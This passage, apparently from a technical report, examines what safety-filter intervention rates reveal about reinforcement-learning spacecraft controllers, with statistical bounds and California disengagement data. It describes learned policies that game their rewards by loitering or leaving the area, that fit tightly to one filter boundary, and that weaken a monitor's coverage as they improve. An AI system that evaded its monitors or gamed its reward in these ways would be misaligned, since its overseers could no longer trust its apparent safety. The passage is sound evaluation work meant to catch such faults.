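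The researchers describe the filter as a hard safety floor that the policy can "leverage". On a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, and a simplified quadrotor, policies trained with the filter waited 1.3 to 1.8 times as long between commands as policies trained without it. The selected policies rarely triggered an override. The cart policy's rate was 0.04%, but it rose to 13.9% when the researchers cut the simulated mass by 30%. The long waits were safe partly because the filter could override the policy when conditions changed.

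These experiments don't show how the same policies would behave without the filter. The comparison policies had trained with neither the filter nor the penalty, so either could explain the difference. Testing the policies with the filter off would also need some care, because they receive a signal indicating whether the filter acted on the previous step.

Choosing which version of each policy to keep also lowered the reported rates. The researchers saved the version with the highest average reward, and this reward included the override penalty. For the cart, the saved versions had the 0.04% rate, while the versions at the end of the same training runs averaged 11.6%. An evaluator should ask how the developers chose the final version, because selection can optimize for a low intervention rate even if the training algorithm never uses that rate.

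### When the intervention rate is a training target

Once training penalizes interventions, a low intervention rate partly measures how well the training algorithm reduced the penalty. The policy may have learned to fly more safely, or it may have become overly cautious, avoiding any maneuver that could trigger the filter. For example, when Haroon and colleagues trained pendulum policies with PPO, some settled on the shortest wait, which is safe but saves no communication. The policy may also have learned exactly where one filter's boundary lies and how to stay just inside it.

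The form of the penalty determines which measure is least trustworthy. A constant penalty of 0.001 per intervention totals 0.1 for a hundred corrections of 0.01 N but only 0.001 for a single correction of 1 N, so it pushes down the number of interventions regardless of their size. A proportional penalty with *w* = 1 totals 0.01 for the hundred small corrections and 1 for the large one, so a policy trained with it may trigger many small interventions to avoid a large one. The evaluator should look especially closely at the measure that the penalty did not target.

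A few tests can distinguish the three explanations:

| Test | Better policy | Timid policy | Policy fitted to one boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task results with the filter on | Good | Slow or incomplete | Good |
| Violations with the filter off | Few | Few | Few, but with little margin |
| Intervention rate after tightening the limit slightly | Stays low | Stays low | Rises sharply |

The filter-off test alone is not enough, because all three policies might pass it. Suppose two policies approach the chief from 100 m, one at 0.40 m/s and the other at 0.28 m/s. A switching filter with the usual limit of 0.405 m/s may not correct either. If the evaluator lowers the limit by 5%, to 0.385 m/s, the filter has to correct the faster policy immediately but not the slower one. Similarly, the evaluator can switch to a different type of filter or count violations of a rule that was not used in training.

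Flying close to a boundary is not necessarily a fault. On the obstacle course, the best safe action often lies on the boundary, and a spacecraft with a deadline may have good reason to approach at nearly the maximum speed. But if a policy flies this way, its low intervention rate applies only to the limit it trained with. The evaluator has to decide whether the remaining margin covers the errors expected in flight.

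## Faults that a low intervention rate does not show

A poorly aligned policy pursues something other than what its designers want, whether or not it breaks a safety constraint. For example, a deputy that circles the chief until time runs out may satisfy every safety constraint but never dock. The filter checks only the constraints written into it, so such a policy can have an intervention rate close to zero.

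Designers can want much more from a controller than their constraints require, as the 2024 inspection study by Dunlap and colleagues shows. Its thruster-failure rule covered only the next 500 seconds, but its reward for finishing the inspection covered the next two days. That reward was normally +1, but it was −1 if the deputy would drift into the chief within the two days. The filter would therefore allow a deputy to finish on course for a collision ten hours later, although the reward penalized that outcome.

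A filter that checks only safety produces a log with little evidence of how well the policy performs its task. Dunlap and colleagues present this narrow role as an advantage, because the policy can concentrate on performance while the filter takes care of safety. That is a good defense of the filter, but it does not make a low intervention rate evidence that the policy performs well. Adding more rules helps only in part. A filter can cap fuel use, for example, but the cap will never trigger an intervention on a deputy that does nothing.

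### Policies that never dock

The 2022 docking study by Hamilton and colleagues gives the clearest case of a useless policy with a low intervention rate. The table shows results for three-dimensional docking with an explicit switching filter turned on.

| Algorithm | Penalty in training | Interventions per episode | Success | Average return |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | Violations | 0 | 90% | 2.0 |
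| PPO | Interventions | 0 | 94% | 2.1 |
| SAC | Violations | 0.6 | 0% | −3.1 |
| SAC | Interventions | 1.7 | 0.5% | −3.2 |

The SAC policies in the third row never docked in 1,000 episodes. Their episodes averaged 984 of a possible 1,000 steps, so most ran out of time. The filter intervened on only 0.06% of steps, so an evaluator who looked only at interventions would see almost no difference between these policies and the PPO policies that docked nine times out of ten.

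The low intervention count was not good evidence of safe flying either. With the filter off, the same SAC policies averaged about 30 violations per episode. Their average return, which includes a penalty for speeding, was −3.1 with the filter on or off, so the filter probably missed many similar violations.

A policy can fail at its task because training did not find the behavior that earns the most reward, or because the reward favored other behavior. An evaluator can tell which by calculating the return of a controller that does complete the task. Here the PPO policies completed it and earned about 2 under the same reward, so the reward did favor docking and SAC failed to learn it. A deputy that held its starting position until time ran out would have scored about −1, also better than the SAC average. Hamilton and colleagues point out that the reward values were chosen with PPO in mind.

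They also write that SAC policies in two-dimensional docking converged quickly, but that "the optimal performance did not result in success". Here "optimal" can only mean the best that SAC found, because PPO averaged 1.7 in that task with the same filter and violation penalty, while SAC averaged −0.7.

### What a reward for points and fuel can teach

In other cases the policy learns its reward well, and the reward is the problem. Inspection policies often train on a reward of this form:

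$$\text{reward} = 0.1 \times \text{points inspected} - w \times \Delta V$$

Here Δ*V* measures fuel use as the total change in speed that the thrusters produce, summed over the three axes, and *w* is the weight on fuel. The reward for one more point offsets the penalty for 0.1/*w* meters per second of Δ*V*. If *w* is 0.1, getting another point raises the policy's total reward only if it takes less than 1 m/s of Δ*V*, and lowers it if it takes more.

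Suppose 90 of the 99 points are easy to inspect and the last nine are hard. The table compares four invented flights under three weights, with the best reward for each weight in bold.

| Flight | Points | Δ*V* (m/s) | *w* = 0.001 | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leaves the area at once | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | −0.1 | **−2.0** |
| Inspects the cheap points, then coasts | 90 | 9 | 8.99 | **8.1** | −9.0 |
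| Inspects everything efficiently | 99 | 21 | **9.88** | 7.8 | −32.1 |
| Inspects everything wastefully | 99 | 74 | 9.83 | 2.5 | −138.1 |

With the smallest weight, the wasteful flight loses only 0.05 more reward than the efficient one, or half a point, so training does little to encourage saving fuel. With the middle weight, skipping the last nine points earns the highest reward. Coasting burns no fuel and this reward has no time penalty, so the deputy may loiter until the episode ends. With the largest weight, leaving earns the highest reward. All four flights could stay within the filter's limits on speed and distance, in which case none would cause an intervention.

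*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection using Illumination* (van Wijk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2023) reports that a policy with too high a fuel weight learned to end the episode as quickly as possible, and that one with too low a weight practically ignored fuel. Even at much lower weights than those in the table, leaving can earn a higher reward than staying, because an untrained policy fires its thrusters more or less at random. At half thrust on every axis, a 12 kg deputy uses 1.25 m/s in each 10-second step. With *w* = 0.1, eight such steps incur the same penalty as crashing into the chief, while flying out of bounds carried no penalty.

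They solved this by starting the weight *w* at 0.001 and raising it by 0.00005 whenever the policy had inspected more than 90% of the points for about 1,500 steps. They lowered the weight again if coverage fell below 80%. The final policies typically inspected more than 98% of the points.

Dunlap and colleagues had a similar problem in their 2024 study, where early policies flew out of bounds to avoid fuel penalties, even though leaving carried a penalty of 1. They added a reward of 0.001 per step for staying in the simulation, but only for the first 3,000 seconds, which is roughly the shortest time a deputy needs to finish. Without that cutoff, a policy could have learned to delay the end of its inspection until just before the time limit, which would have earned it about 0.9 more.

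A filter catches this sort of fault only if the fault would also violate a constraint. The filter in the 2024 study kept the deputy within 800 m of the chief, the distance at which the episode would have ended, so it would have intervened if a policy had steered the deputy beyond that distance. The filter in the quadrotor experiments allowed distances up to 1,000 m, so a policy trained to end the episode by reaching 800 m could do so without triggering it.

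The policies that Dunlap and colleagues considered for those quadrotor experiments show how far reward and success can diverge. The policies were trained with *w* = 0.1 and no filter. Some observed only position and velocity, while others also observed the Sun's angle, the number of points inspected and the direction of the nearest uninspected cluster.

| Policy | Points inspected | Δ*V* (m/s) | Success | Reward |
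|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best, full observations | 96.5 | 10.0 | 78% | 8.61 |
| Baseline, full observations | 90.5 | 14.4 | 40% | 7.56 |
| Best, position and velocity only | 95.3 | 36.2 | 93% | 5.83 |
| Baseline, position and velocity only | 98.6 | 73.6 | 59% | 2.50 |

The policy that succeeded most often ranks third by reward. Whether it is better depends on whether saving fuel or completing inspections matters more for the mission, which cannot be determined from an intervention log.

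The policy in the last row wasted fuel for a different reason. In one simulated flight, it inspected almost every point within 350 seconds using less than 5 m/s, then kept orbiting and burning fuel to find the last few. The reward discouraged this, but the policy could not observe which points it had missed, so changing *w* would be the wrong fix.

An evaluator should measure fuel use and coverage separately from the intervention rate, both with the filter on and with it off, because the filter can affect either one. Policies trained with a filter used extra fuel, and in one laboratory run filtering left some points uninspected.

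### States missing from the log

A policy may also behave badly in states that the filter keeps it from reaching. This is a sampling problem. The intervention rate is an average over the states that the filtered spacecraft visits, and a state it never visits has no weight in the average. Divide the states into those near a collision and all the others, and let *p* be the share of timesteps near a collision:

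$$\text{intervention rate} = p \times \text{rate near a collision} + (1-p) \times \text{rate elsewhere}$$

Suppose the policy proposes an unsafe action in every near-collision state and nowhere else. If the filter keeps *p* at 0.1%, the intervention rate is 0.1%. If the filter acts early enough to keep *p* at zero, the rate is zero, just as it would be if the policy handled those states perfectly.

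In the pendulum experiments by Hamilton and colleagues, the PPO policies trained on corrected data completed every 200-step episode with the filter but lasted only about 65 steps without it. The filter intervened about 28 times per episode, so the policies proposed acceptable actions on 86% of steps. However, the filter had already corrected their earlier mistakes by then. Without the filter, a mistake carried over into the next state.

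An intervention rate of 14% is at least a warning, but a policy with a much lower rate can still fail occasionally, and for a spacecraft that failure might be a collision. In a group of SAC policies trained with a filter and no penalty, the filter intervened only 0.037 times per episode, or on about one step in 5,400. With the filter off, the average episode lasted 199.8 steps instead of 200, with a standard deviation of 6.1. These figures are consistent with a single failure in 1,000 episodes, in which the pendulum tipped over after about seven steps.

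Experiments on robots that avoid each other give more direct evidence that missing states cause the failures. Gadipudi and colleagues trained policies only on the safe actions that the filter had executed. In unfiltered tests with three robots and four obstacles, the robots collided in 8% of episodes. With 16 robots and two obstacles, they collided in every episode, because the training data contained no situations that crowded. When the training data also included the artificial near-collision states described earlier, these rates fell to 0% and 7%.

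They also proved a bound that makes the sampling problem precise. It applies to robots whose commands set their velocity directly, which is simpler than a spacecraft:

$$P(\text{collision with a given obstacle at a given step}) \le \frac{C \; \mathbb{E}_D[\nu^2]}{(k\rho)^2}$$

Here ν is the amount by which the policy's action breaks the barrier condition, *D* is the distribution of test states on which the evaluator measures ν, *k* sets how quickly the safety margin may shrink, and ρ is the width of the buffer around the obstacle. The coverage constant *C* limits how much more often the unfiltered robot visits any region than *D* does. If a region contains 20% of the states the unfiltered robot visits but only 0.01% of the test states, *C* is at least 2,000. If the unfiltered robot visits a region that the test states don't cover, no finite *C* exists and the bound gives no guarantee, however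 small the average of ν² is.

For this reason, a log of filtered flights is a poor choice of *D*, but an evaluator can choose the test states instead. Gadipudi and colleagues placed robots close to obstacles and moving toward them. The equivalent for docking is a deputy near the chief and slightly over the speed limit. The evaluator can feed such states to the policy and calculate ν for each proposed action without flying anything. Unfiltered simulations started from the worst of these states then show whether the policy recovers.

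### Reading the rate together with task performance

An intervention rate is more informative alongside a measure of task performance, and neither can replace the other. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent trained without a filter in a simulated grid world with lava reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

The four combinations in the table suggest different explanations and next tests. We call a rate high or low by comparing it with the rate for a reference controller with the same filter.

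| Rate | Task performance | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | A good policy; a policy fitted to one boundary; hidden faults in states it has not visited | Unfiltered runs that start near the boundary, and a slightly tighter limit |
| Low | Poor | Failed training; excessive caution; a reward that favors another goal | Compare its return with that of a controller that completes the task |
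| High | Good | Dependence on the filter; unsafe proposals that training never discouraged; a filter that intervenes early; a filter that does part of the task | Filter-off test, then replays from the start of each run of interventions |
| High | Poor | A poor policy; a filter that blocks the task; corrections that lead to unfamiliar states | Filter-off test, then a reference controller with the same filter |

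The docking study contains examples of all four. The table gives success rates with the filter on and off.

| Policies | Intervention rate | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO, 3D, explicit switching, intervention penalty | 0% | 94% | 93% |
| SAC, 3D, explicit switching, violation penalty | 0.06% | 0% | 0.1% |
| PPO, 2D, explicit optimizing, no penalty | 88% | 96% | 23% |
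| PPO, 2D, explicit optimizing, intervention penalty | 39% | 93% | 80% |
| PPO, 3D, implicit optimizing, violation penalty | 100% | 3% | 80% |
| PPO, 2D, explicit switching, corrected data | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A high intervention rate with good performance is the hardest combination to interpret. The third and fourth groups both docked in more than 90% of filtered episodes despite frequent interventions, but only the fourth could usually dock without the filter. Even that group needed the filter to stay within the speed limit.

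Markgraf and colleagues describe training with the filter in the environment as a search for the best "unsafe policy" for the filtered system, so frequent unsafe proposals need not be a flaw while the filter stays on. But a policy can learn to avoid corrections, as Wu and colleagues argue their robots did. If a policy keeps triggering its filter, the evaluator should find out why before accepting that policy and filter work well together.

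The filter may also account for some of the controller's task performance. At the start of training in the 2024 inspection study, policies with a filter already inspected almost all the points, while those without one inspected very few. The filter prevented crashes, kept the deputy in range and stopped it from pointing its sensor at the Sun, so a nearly untrained network could get a good inspection score.

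When a controller has a high intervention rate and performs poorly, the filter may be causing the poor performance, as it did for the fifth group in the table. The sixth group performed just as badly with the filter on, but it also failed every time without it.

Corrections that lead to unfamiliar states are another possible cause. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested a filter that keeps a robot on its policy's planned path. The robot's task success was up to 68% higher than with filters that react by changing the path, such as those based on barrier conditions. More varied training can also help. *Intervention-Robust VLA* reports that demonstrating several ways to do the same task, without increasing the number of demonstrations, raised the rate of safe successes from 0% to as much as 90%.

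A filter-off test alone may not show that a policy performs poorly after a correction, because the policy may do well when nothing pushes it off its usual path. To check for this, the evaluator can save the states that follow a correction and start unfiltered runs from them. If the policy succeeds from its normal starting points but fails from these states, it needs training on a wider range of states or a filter that disturbs its path less.

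## How many runs are needed before a low rate means anything

A filter that never intervenes during a test may still intervene later. In the 2022 docking study by Hamilton and colleagues, for example, an explicit switching filter never intervened during 1,000 three-dimensional episodes flown by one group of PPO policies. The true intervention rate could still be well above zero, and how far above depends on how much independent evidence those episodes contain.

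### Zero interventions in 1,000 runs

If a single policy flies 1,000 runs, each from an independently chosen starting state, and the filter has probability *p* of intervening at least once in a run, the chance of seeing no interventions in the whole test is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. If *p* were 1%, this chance would be about 1 in 23,000, so a test with no interventions practically rules that value out. If *p* were 0.1%, the chance would be 37%, so the same result would be unsurprising.

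The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test has only a 5% chance. For *N* runs:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

With 1,000 runs and no interventions, the bound is 0.3%. One run with an intervention raises it to 0.47%, and two raise it to 0.63%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, regard random testing as feasible for failure probabilities down to about that level. They add that the test cases must occur with the same probabilities as in real operation.

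The calculation has to count runs rather than timesteps, because the spacecraft's state barely changes from one step to the next and most steps add little new evidence. A thousand runs of 700 steps contain 700,000 steps, and treating those steps as independent would wrongly put the bound at about 0.0004% per step.

### Ten policies with 100 runs each

The 1,000 docking episodes came from ten policies that flew 100 episodes each. Runs of the same policy tend to have similar results, because chance in training makes some policies much better than others. Let *X* be 1 for a run with an intervention and 0 for a run without one, and let σ² be its variance. Suppose that two runs of the same policy have correlation ρ, and that runs of different policies are independent. The sum over *R* runs of one policy then has *R* variance terms and *R*(*R* − 1) covariance terms:

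$$\text{Var}(\text{sum}) = R\sigma^2 + R(R-1)\rho\sigma^2 = R\sigma^2\,[1+(R-1)\rho]$$

Averaging over all the runs of *K* policies gives

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{KR}\,[1+(R-1)\rho]$$

If the runs were independent, the variance would be σ²/*KR*. The factor in brackets, called the design effect, is how many times larger the correlation makes the variance. With 100 runs per policy and ρ = 0.5, it is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The 1,000 runs therefore give the same precision as 1,000/50.5, or about 20, independent runs.

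The docking study allows a rough check of whether a correlation of 0.5 is too high. Its four similarly trained groups had unfiltered success rates from 20% to 47%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. If the 1,000 episodes in each group had been independent, the standard deviation would have been about 1.5 points. The ratio of the variances is about 63, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. Four groups are too few for a precise estimate, and the correlation for interventions may differ from the one for docking.

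Twenty clean runs give an upper bound of about 14%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent runs. A rate this high could go unnoticed. Suppose 26% of the policies from some training method trigger the filter in 57% of their runs, and the rest never do. The average rate is then 15% and the correlation ρ is 0.5, but there is a 5% chance that a sample of ten policies includes none of the bad ones, so that all 1,000 runs are clean. The exact bound depends on how the rates vary between policies. If they follow a beta distribution, a smoother spread often used for proportions, the bound is about 6% at the same correlation. We can't tell from a clean test which bound applies, because without interventions there is no variation from which to estimate ρ. It has to be estimated from other policies or other measures.

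### One policy or a training method

Testing one frozen policy a thousand times bounds that policy's rate at 0.3%, but gives almost no evidence about the next policy from the same training setup. An evaluator who has to approve one controller for flight needs this kind of sample. A team that plans to retrain its controller before every mission needs evidence about the training method, which it can get from a hundred runs of each of ten policies, though this gives a looser bound of about 3% for each individual policy.

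For questions about the method, extra runs of the same policies soon become almost worthless. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5.

| Policies | Runs per policy | Total runs | Design effect | Worth in independent runs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 50.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 500.5 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 10.5 | 95 |

The docking researchers would have learned nearly as much about their training methods from ten runs per policy as they did from a hundred. Training more policies would have helped far more than the extra runs did, but training takes much more compute than testing.

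A low rate can also mislead when a team picks the best policy from a batch. Suppose the team tests ten policies for 100 runs each, and each policy has a 2% chance of triggering the filter in any run. Each has a 13% chance of 100 clean runs, so there is a 76% chance that at least one has a perfect record. If the team picks that policy because of its record, the record is no longer fair evidence, and the policy needs a fresh set of runs.

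### Using the smallest safety margin

A yes-or-no count does not distinguish a run that came within 0.001 m/s of the speed limit from one that never came within 0.1 m/s. Recording the smallest safety margin in each run preserves this difference. The margins should come from unfiltered runs, because the filter keeps margins from falling below zero.

Extreme-value methods use the near misses to estimate the probability of a violation that the test never produced. The evaluator chooses a low threshold *u* and looks only at runs whose smallest margin was below it. For many distributions, the shortfalls below a sufficiently low threshold roughly follow a generalized Pareto distribution, with a scale *s* and a shape ξ. This gives

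$$P(\text{margin} < 0) = P(\text{margin} < u)\left(1+\frac{\xi u}{s}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

When ξ is zero, the last factor becomes exp(−*u*/*s*).

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 clean runs had a smallest margin below 0.05 m/s, with an average shortfall of 0.01 m/s. If ξ is 0, the estimated probability of a violation is 0.05 × exp(−5), or 0.034% per run, about a ninth of the bound from counting. With the same average shortfall, the estimate is 0.087% if ξ is 0.2 and 0.0006% if ξ is −0.2. Fifty shortfalls are too few to distinguish between these values of ξ, so the evaluator should report the whole range of estimates.

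The method also assumes that violations have the same causes as near misses and are only more severe. This is reasonable for a policy that sometimes brakes a little late, but it fails for one that reverses its thrust under a rare lighting condition, because such a fault may produce no near misses.

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. If conditions *x* occur with probability *p*(*x*) in operation and *q*(*x*) in the test, the estimate is

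$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{violation in run } i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a large navigation error occurs in 1 in 1,000 missions, and the evaluator puts it into half of 1,000 simulated runs. If 20 of those 500 runs end in a violation and none of the others do, each violation gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate is 20 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.004%. Ordinary sampling would need about 25,000 runs to produce one violation on average.

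To choose which conditions to oversample, the evaluator can run a first batch, take the 10% of runs with the smallest safety margins, shift the sampling toward their conditions, and repeat. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the assumed frequency of each condition matches its frequency in operation. The estimate also misses violations caused by conditions that the test never samples, and a few runs with very large weights can make it unstable.

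Adaptive stress testing searches for failures directly. A second learning algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise and thruster errors. It earns more reward for likelier disturbances, and if the run ends without a violation, it loses reward in proportion to the smallest margin. This penalty guides the search before it has found any failure. A successful search returns a likely path to a violation, but not a failure rate. Engineers can study the path and use it as a starting point for importance sampling. An unsuccessful search may only mean that the algorithm stopped making progress or that the simulator lacks a disturbance that would cause a failure.

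### From interventions to accidents

For an accident to happen, the policy has to need the filter and the filter has to fail:

$$P(\text{accident}) = P(\text{filter needed}) \times P(\text{filter fails} \mid \text{filter needed})$$

If the probability that a run needs the filter equals the 0.3% bound, and separate tests found that the filter fails 1% of the time, the probability of an accident is 0.003 × 0.01 = 0.00003 per run, or three accidents per 100,000 runs.

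This product is correct only if the 1% applies to the situations in which this policy needs the filter. It could be wrong if, in 1 run in 1,000, a shared navigation error like the one described earlier made the policy fly too fast and kept the filter from detecting the excess speed.

| | Runs with the error | Other runs | All runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of runs | 0.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Filter needed | 100% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
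| Filter would fail if needed | 100% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Accident | 100% | 0.0018% | 0.102% |

The overall figures are still 0.3% and 1%, but accidents are 34 times as frequent because the filter fails about a third of the times this policy needs it. The intervention log would not show this, since the filter does not intervene in the runs that end in an accident. The log would record an intervention rate of about 0.2%, which is lower than the rate at which the policy needs the filter.

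Littlewood and Rushby describe this problem for safety systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. If each channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, it is wrong to claim that both fail on only 1 in a million, because some demands are hard for both. The probability that both fail is

$$p_A\,p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

where θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are the two channels' chances of failing on each kind of demand. In the spacecraft example, the product is 0.00003 and the covariance is 0.00099. The covariance is usually unknown and hard to estimate.

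Their way around it grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two shutdown systems. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is hard-wired and much simpler. For a channel that simple, assessors can estimate the probability that it has any design fault, rather than how often it fails. Whether a fault is present doesn't depend on the current demand, so a failure of the complex channel does not make one more likely. The chance that both channels fail is then at most the complex channel's failure probability times the probability that the simple one has a fault. This bound is pessimistic because it assumes that a faulty simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extended the approach to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

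A safety filter resembles the simple channel if engineers can verify it thoroughly, as they might for an explicit filter with one formula. A neural network trained to act as a filter could hardly support such a claim. For a monitor that watches a working controller, Littlewood and Rushby add a term for whatever the two share:

$$\text{rate of undetected failures} \le M + F_A \times P_B$$

*M* is the failure rate due to shared parts such as sensors, *F*<sub>A</sub> is the controller's rate of other failures, and *P*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. With the navigation error above, *M* is 0.001 and *F*<sub>A</sub> is 0.002 per run. If *P*<sub>B</sub> is 0.001, which they consider a modest claim, the bound is 0.001002. Proving the filter perfect would lower the bound by only 0.000002. A second, independent measurement of closing speed would lower it far more by reducing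 *M*.

A monitor can also cause harm by acting when it should not. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. It worked as specified, so proving it free of faults would not have helped.

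### When a better controller weakens its monitor

Separate sensors do not make a controller and its monitor independent. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a learned driver and an emergency-braking monitor with its own laser scanner. They saved five versions of the driver at successive stages of training and tested each in 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed the recorded drives with the monitor on to measure its coverage, the share of crashes it prevented. The table compares the second version with the fifth.

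| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Normal traffic** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

The later driver was safer alone, but with the monitor it was slightly more dangerous in normal traffic and 18% more dangerous in heavier traffic. It had learned to avoid many of the crashes the monitor could have prevented, so the remaining crashes included a larger share that the monitor couldn't prevent. Combining the later driver's crash rate with the monitor's old coverage would have understated crashes by 39%, averaged over all four traffic levels.

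Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that such reversals are common. Their car still crashed every few kilometers without the monitor, and their setup did not allow the monitor to cause crashes. But one example is enough to show that needing the filter less does not guarantee fewer accidents. After retraining a spacecraft policy, a team should measure the filter's failure rate again.

If a policy needs its filter in 0.3% of runs, 1,000 runs test the filter only about three times. Showing that the filter fails in at most 1% of such cases takes about 300 of them without a failure, or about 100,000 runs. Multiplying the two rates then gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the accident rate, but 100,000 runs without an accident would give the same bound directly. Estimating the rates separately saves work only if the evaluator can produce those cases more easily, for example by starting runs in dangerous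 states. Those states have to resemble the ones this policy gets into.

### What California learned from disengagement reports

Self-driving cars have a much larger operating record of a similar measure, called disengagements. When companies test these cars with a safety driver, the driver acts as the filter, and a disengagement is roughly equivalent to an intervention. The California Department of Motor Vehicles has required annual disengagement reports from companies with testing permits since 2014, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The latest reports cover more than 9 million miles driven between December 2024 and November 2025. They exclude cars operating under deployment permits, which are for commercial service.

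Researchers have often used these reports to measure reliability. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) modeled disengagements from a two-year period in which 34 manufacturers reported them. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) used the disengagement rate as a proxy for reliability when planning tests, and *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) still treats that rate as representative of how reliable a car's AI is.

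Others objected that disengagement counts mix very different events. A 2019 blog post, *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, called the count a messy statistic because teams reported different things and some disengagements mattered more than others. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the companies themselves were questioning the data's value, although the US public had no other standardized measure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the data do not show the cause of a failure or the type of road. The lowest rate in 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles, but a company could achieve a low rate by driving on easy roads.

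The count also depends on the safety driver, much as an intervention rate depends on the filter's settings. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites research in which disengagements by drivers and by the cars' software rose and fell together. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a survey in which automatic disengagements became rarer with experience, while the rate of manual ones stayed high. Both relate the pattern to drivers' trust in the technology. A nervous driver can therefore make a good system look poor. The DMV states that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. They are more useful for following one company whose roads, drivers and reporting rules stay the same.

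Even official descriptions of the old rule differ. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as a deactivation after a technology failure or when safety required it. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the rule covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The DMV dropped the reports because, in its words, they did not provide "meaningful safety insights". Industry interests may also have played a part, since the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records complaints that the reports were burdensome and included too many routine events.

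The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. They replace disengagement reports with reports on more specific events:

- system failures that lead a test driver to take over
- driverless cars that stop in a traffic lane and need a person to move them
- hard braking, meaning a loss of at least 3 m/s at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more

Companies must also report miles driven and crashes. Most of these duties apply to both testing and commercial service, but the braking reports apply only to testing. The California DMV's January text (2026) called for monthly reports from companies that test, starting 120 days after the rules take effect. A braking report includes what triggered the braking and how much speed the car lost, which are similar to the active constraint and the correction size in a filter's log.

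Separating events by location can matter as much as separating them by type. Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the DMV banned Waymo's cars from state freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard" after several incidents. An average over all roads can hide a problem on one type of road, just as an average over all starting states can hide a problem near the chief.

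California's new rules require a light vehicle to complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before its maker can apply to test it without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If failures occur independently, 50,000 miles without a system failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3/50,000 per mile, or 60 failures per million miles. The distance alone is therefore weak evidence, and manufacturers must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

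## Whether low rates in simulation predict behavior in operation

A confidence bound from simulated runs applies only to the conditions in the simulator. In operation, the spacecraft may start from other positions, measure its speed less accurately, or brake more weakly than the simulator assumed. Each of these differences can raise or lower the intervention rate and can also make it meaningless as evidence of safety.

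### States, noise and the filter's model

The intervention rate depends on which states the spacecraft visits. Suppose a policy triggers its filter in 1% of approaches from ahead of the chief and 20% of approaches from below. If 95% of the simulated approaches start ahead and the rest start below, the overall rate is 1.95%. With the same policy and filter, the rate in operation would be 10.5% if half of the approaches started below and the rest ahead, and 1% if all of them started ahead. Reporting a separate rate for each type of approach avoids this confusion, but the simulation provides no rate for types it left out.

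Noise affects both the filter and the policy. Suppose a filter intervenes whenever the measured closing speed exceeds the docking limit, which is about 0.405 m/s at 100 m. With exact measurements, a deputy closing at 0.35 m/s at that distance never triggers it. If the speed readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s, about 0.3% of them will trigger it, and with 0.05 m/s about 13% will. With the larger errors, the filter would also miss real violations, since about 19% of readings at a true speed of 0.45 m/s would fall below the limit. A constant error, like the faulty speed reading described earlier, can prevent the filter from intervening throughout an approach.

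A team can check for this effect before flight by simulating sensor errors and recording the intervention rate at each noise level. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* also tested its filter with positions estimated from camera images, and a spacecraft team could test its own filter with position estimates from its navigation software.

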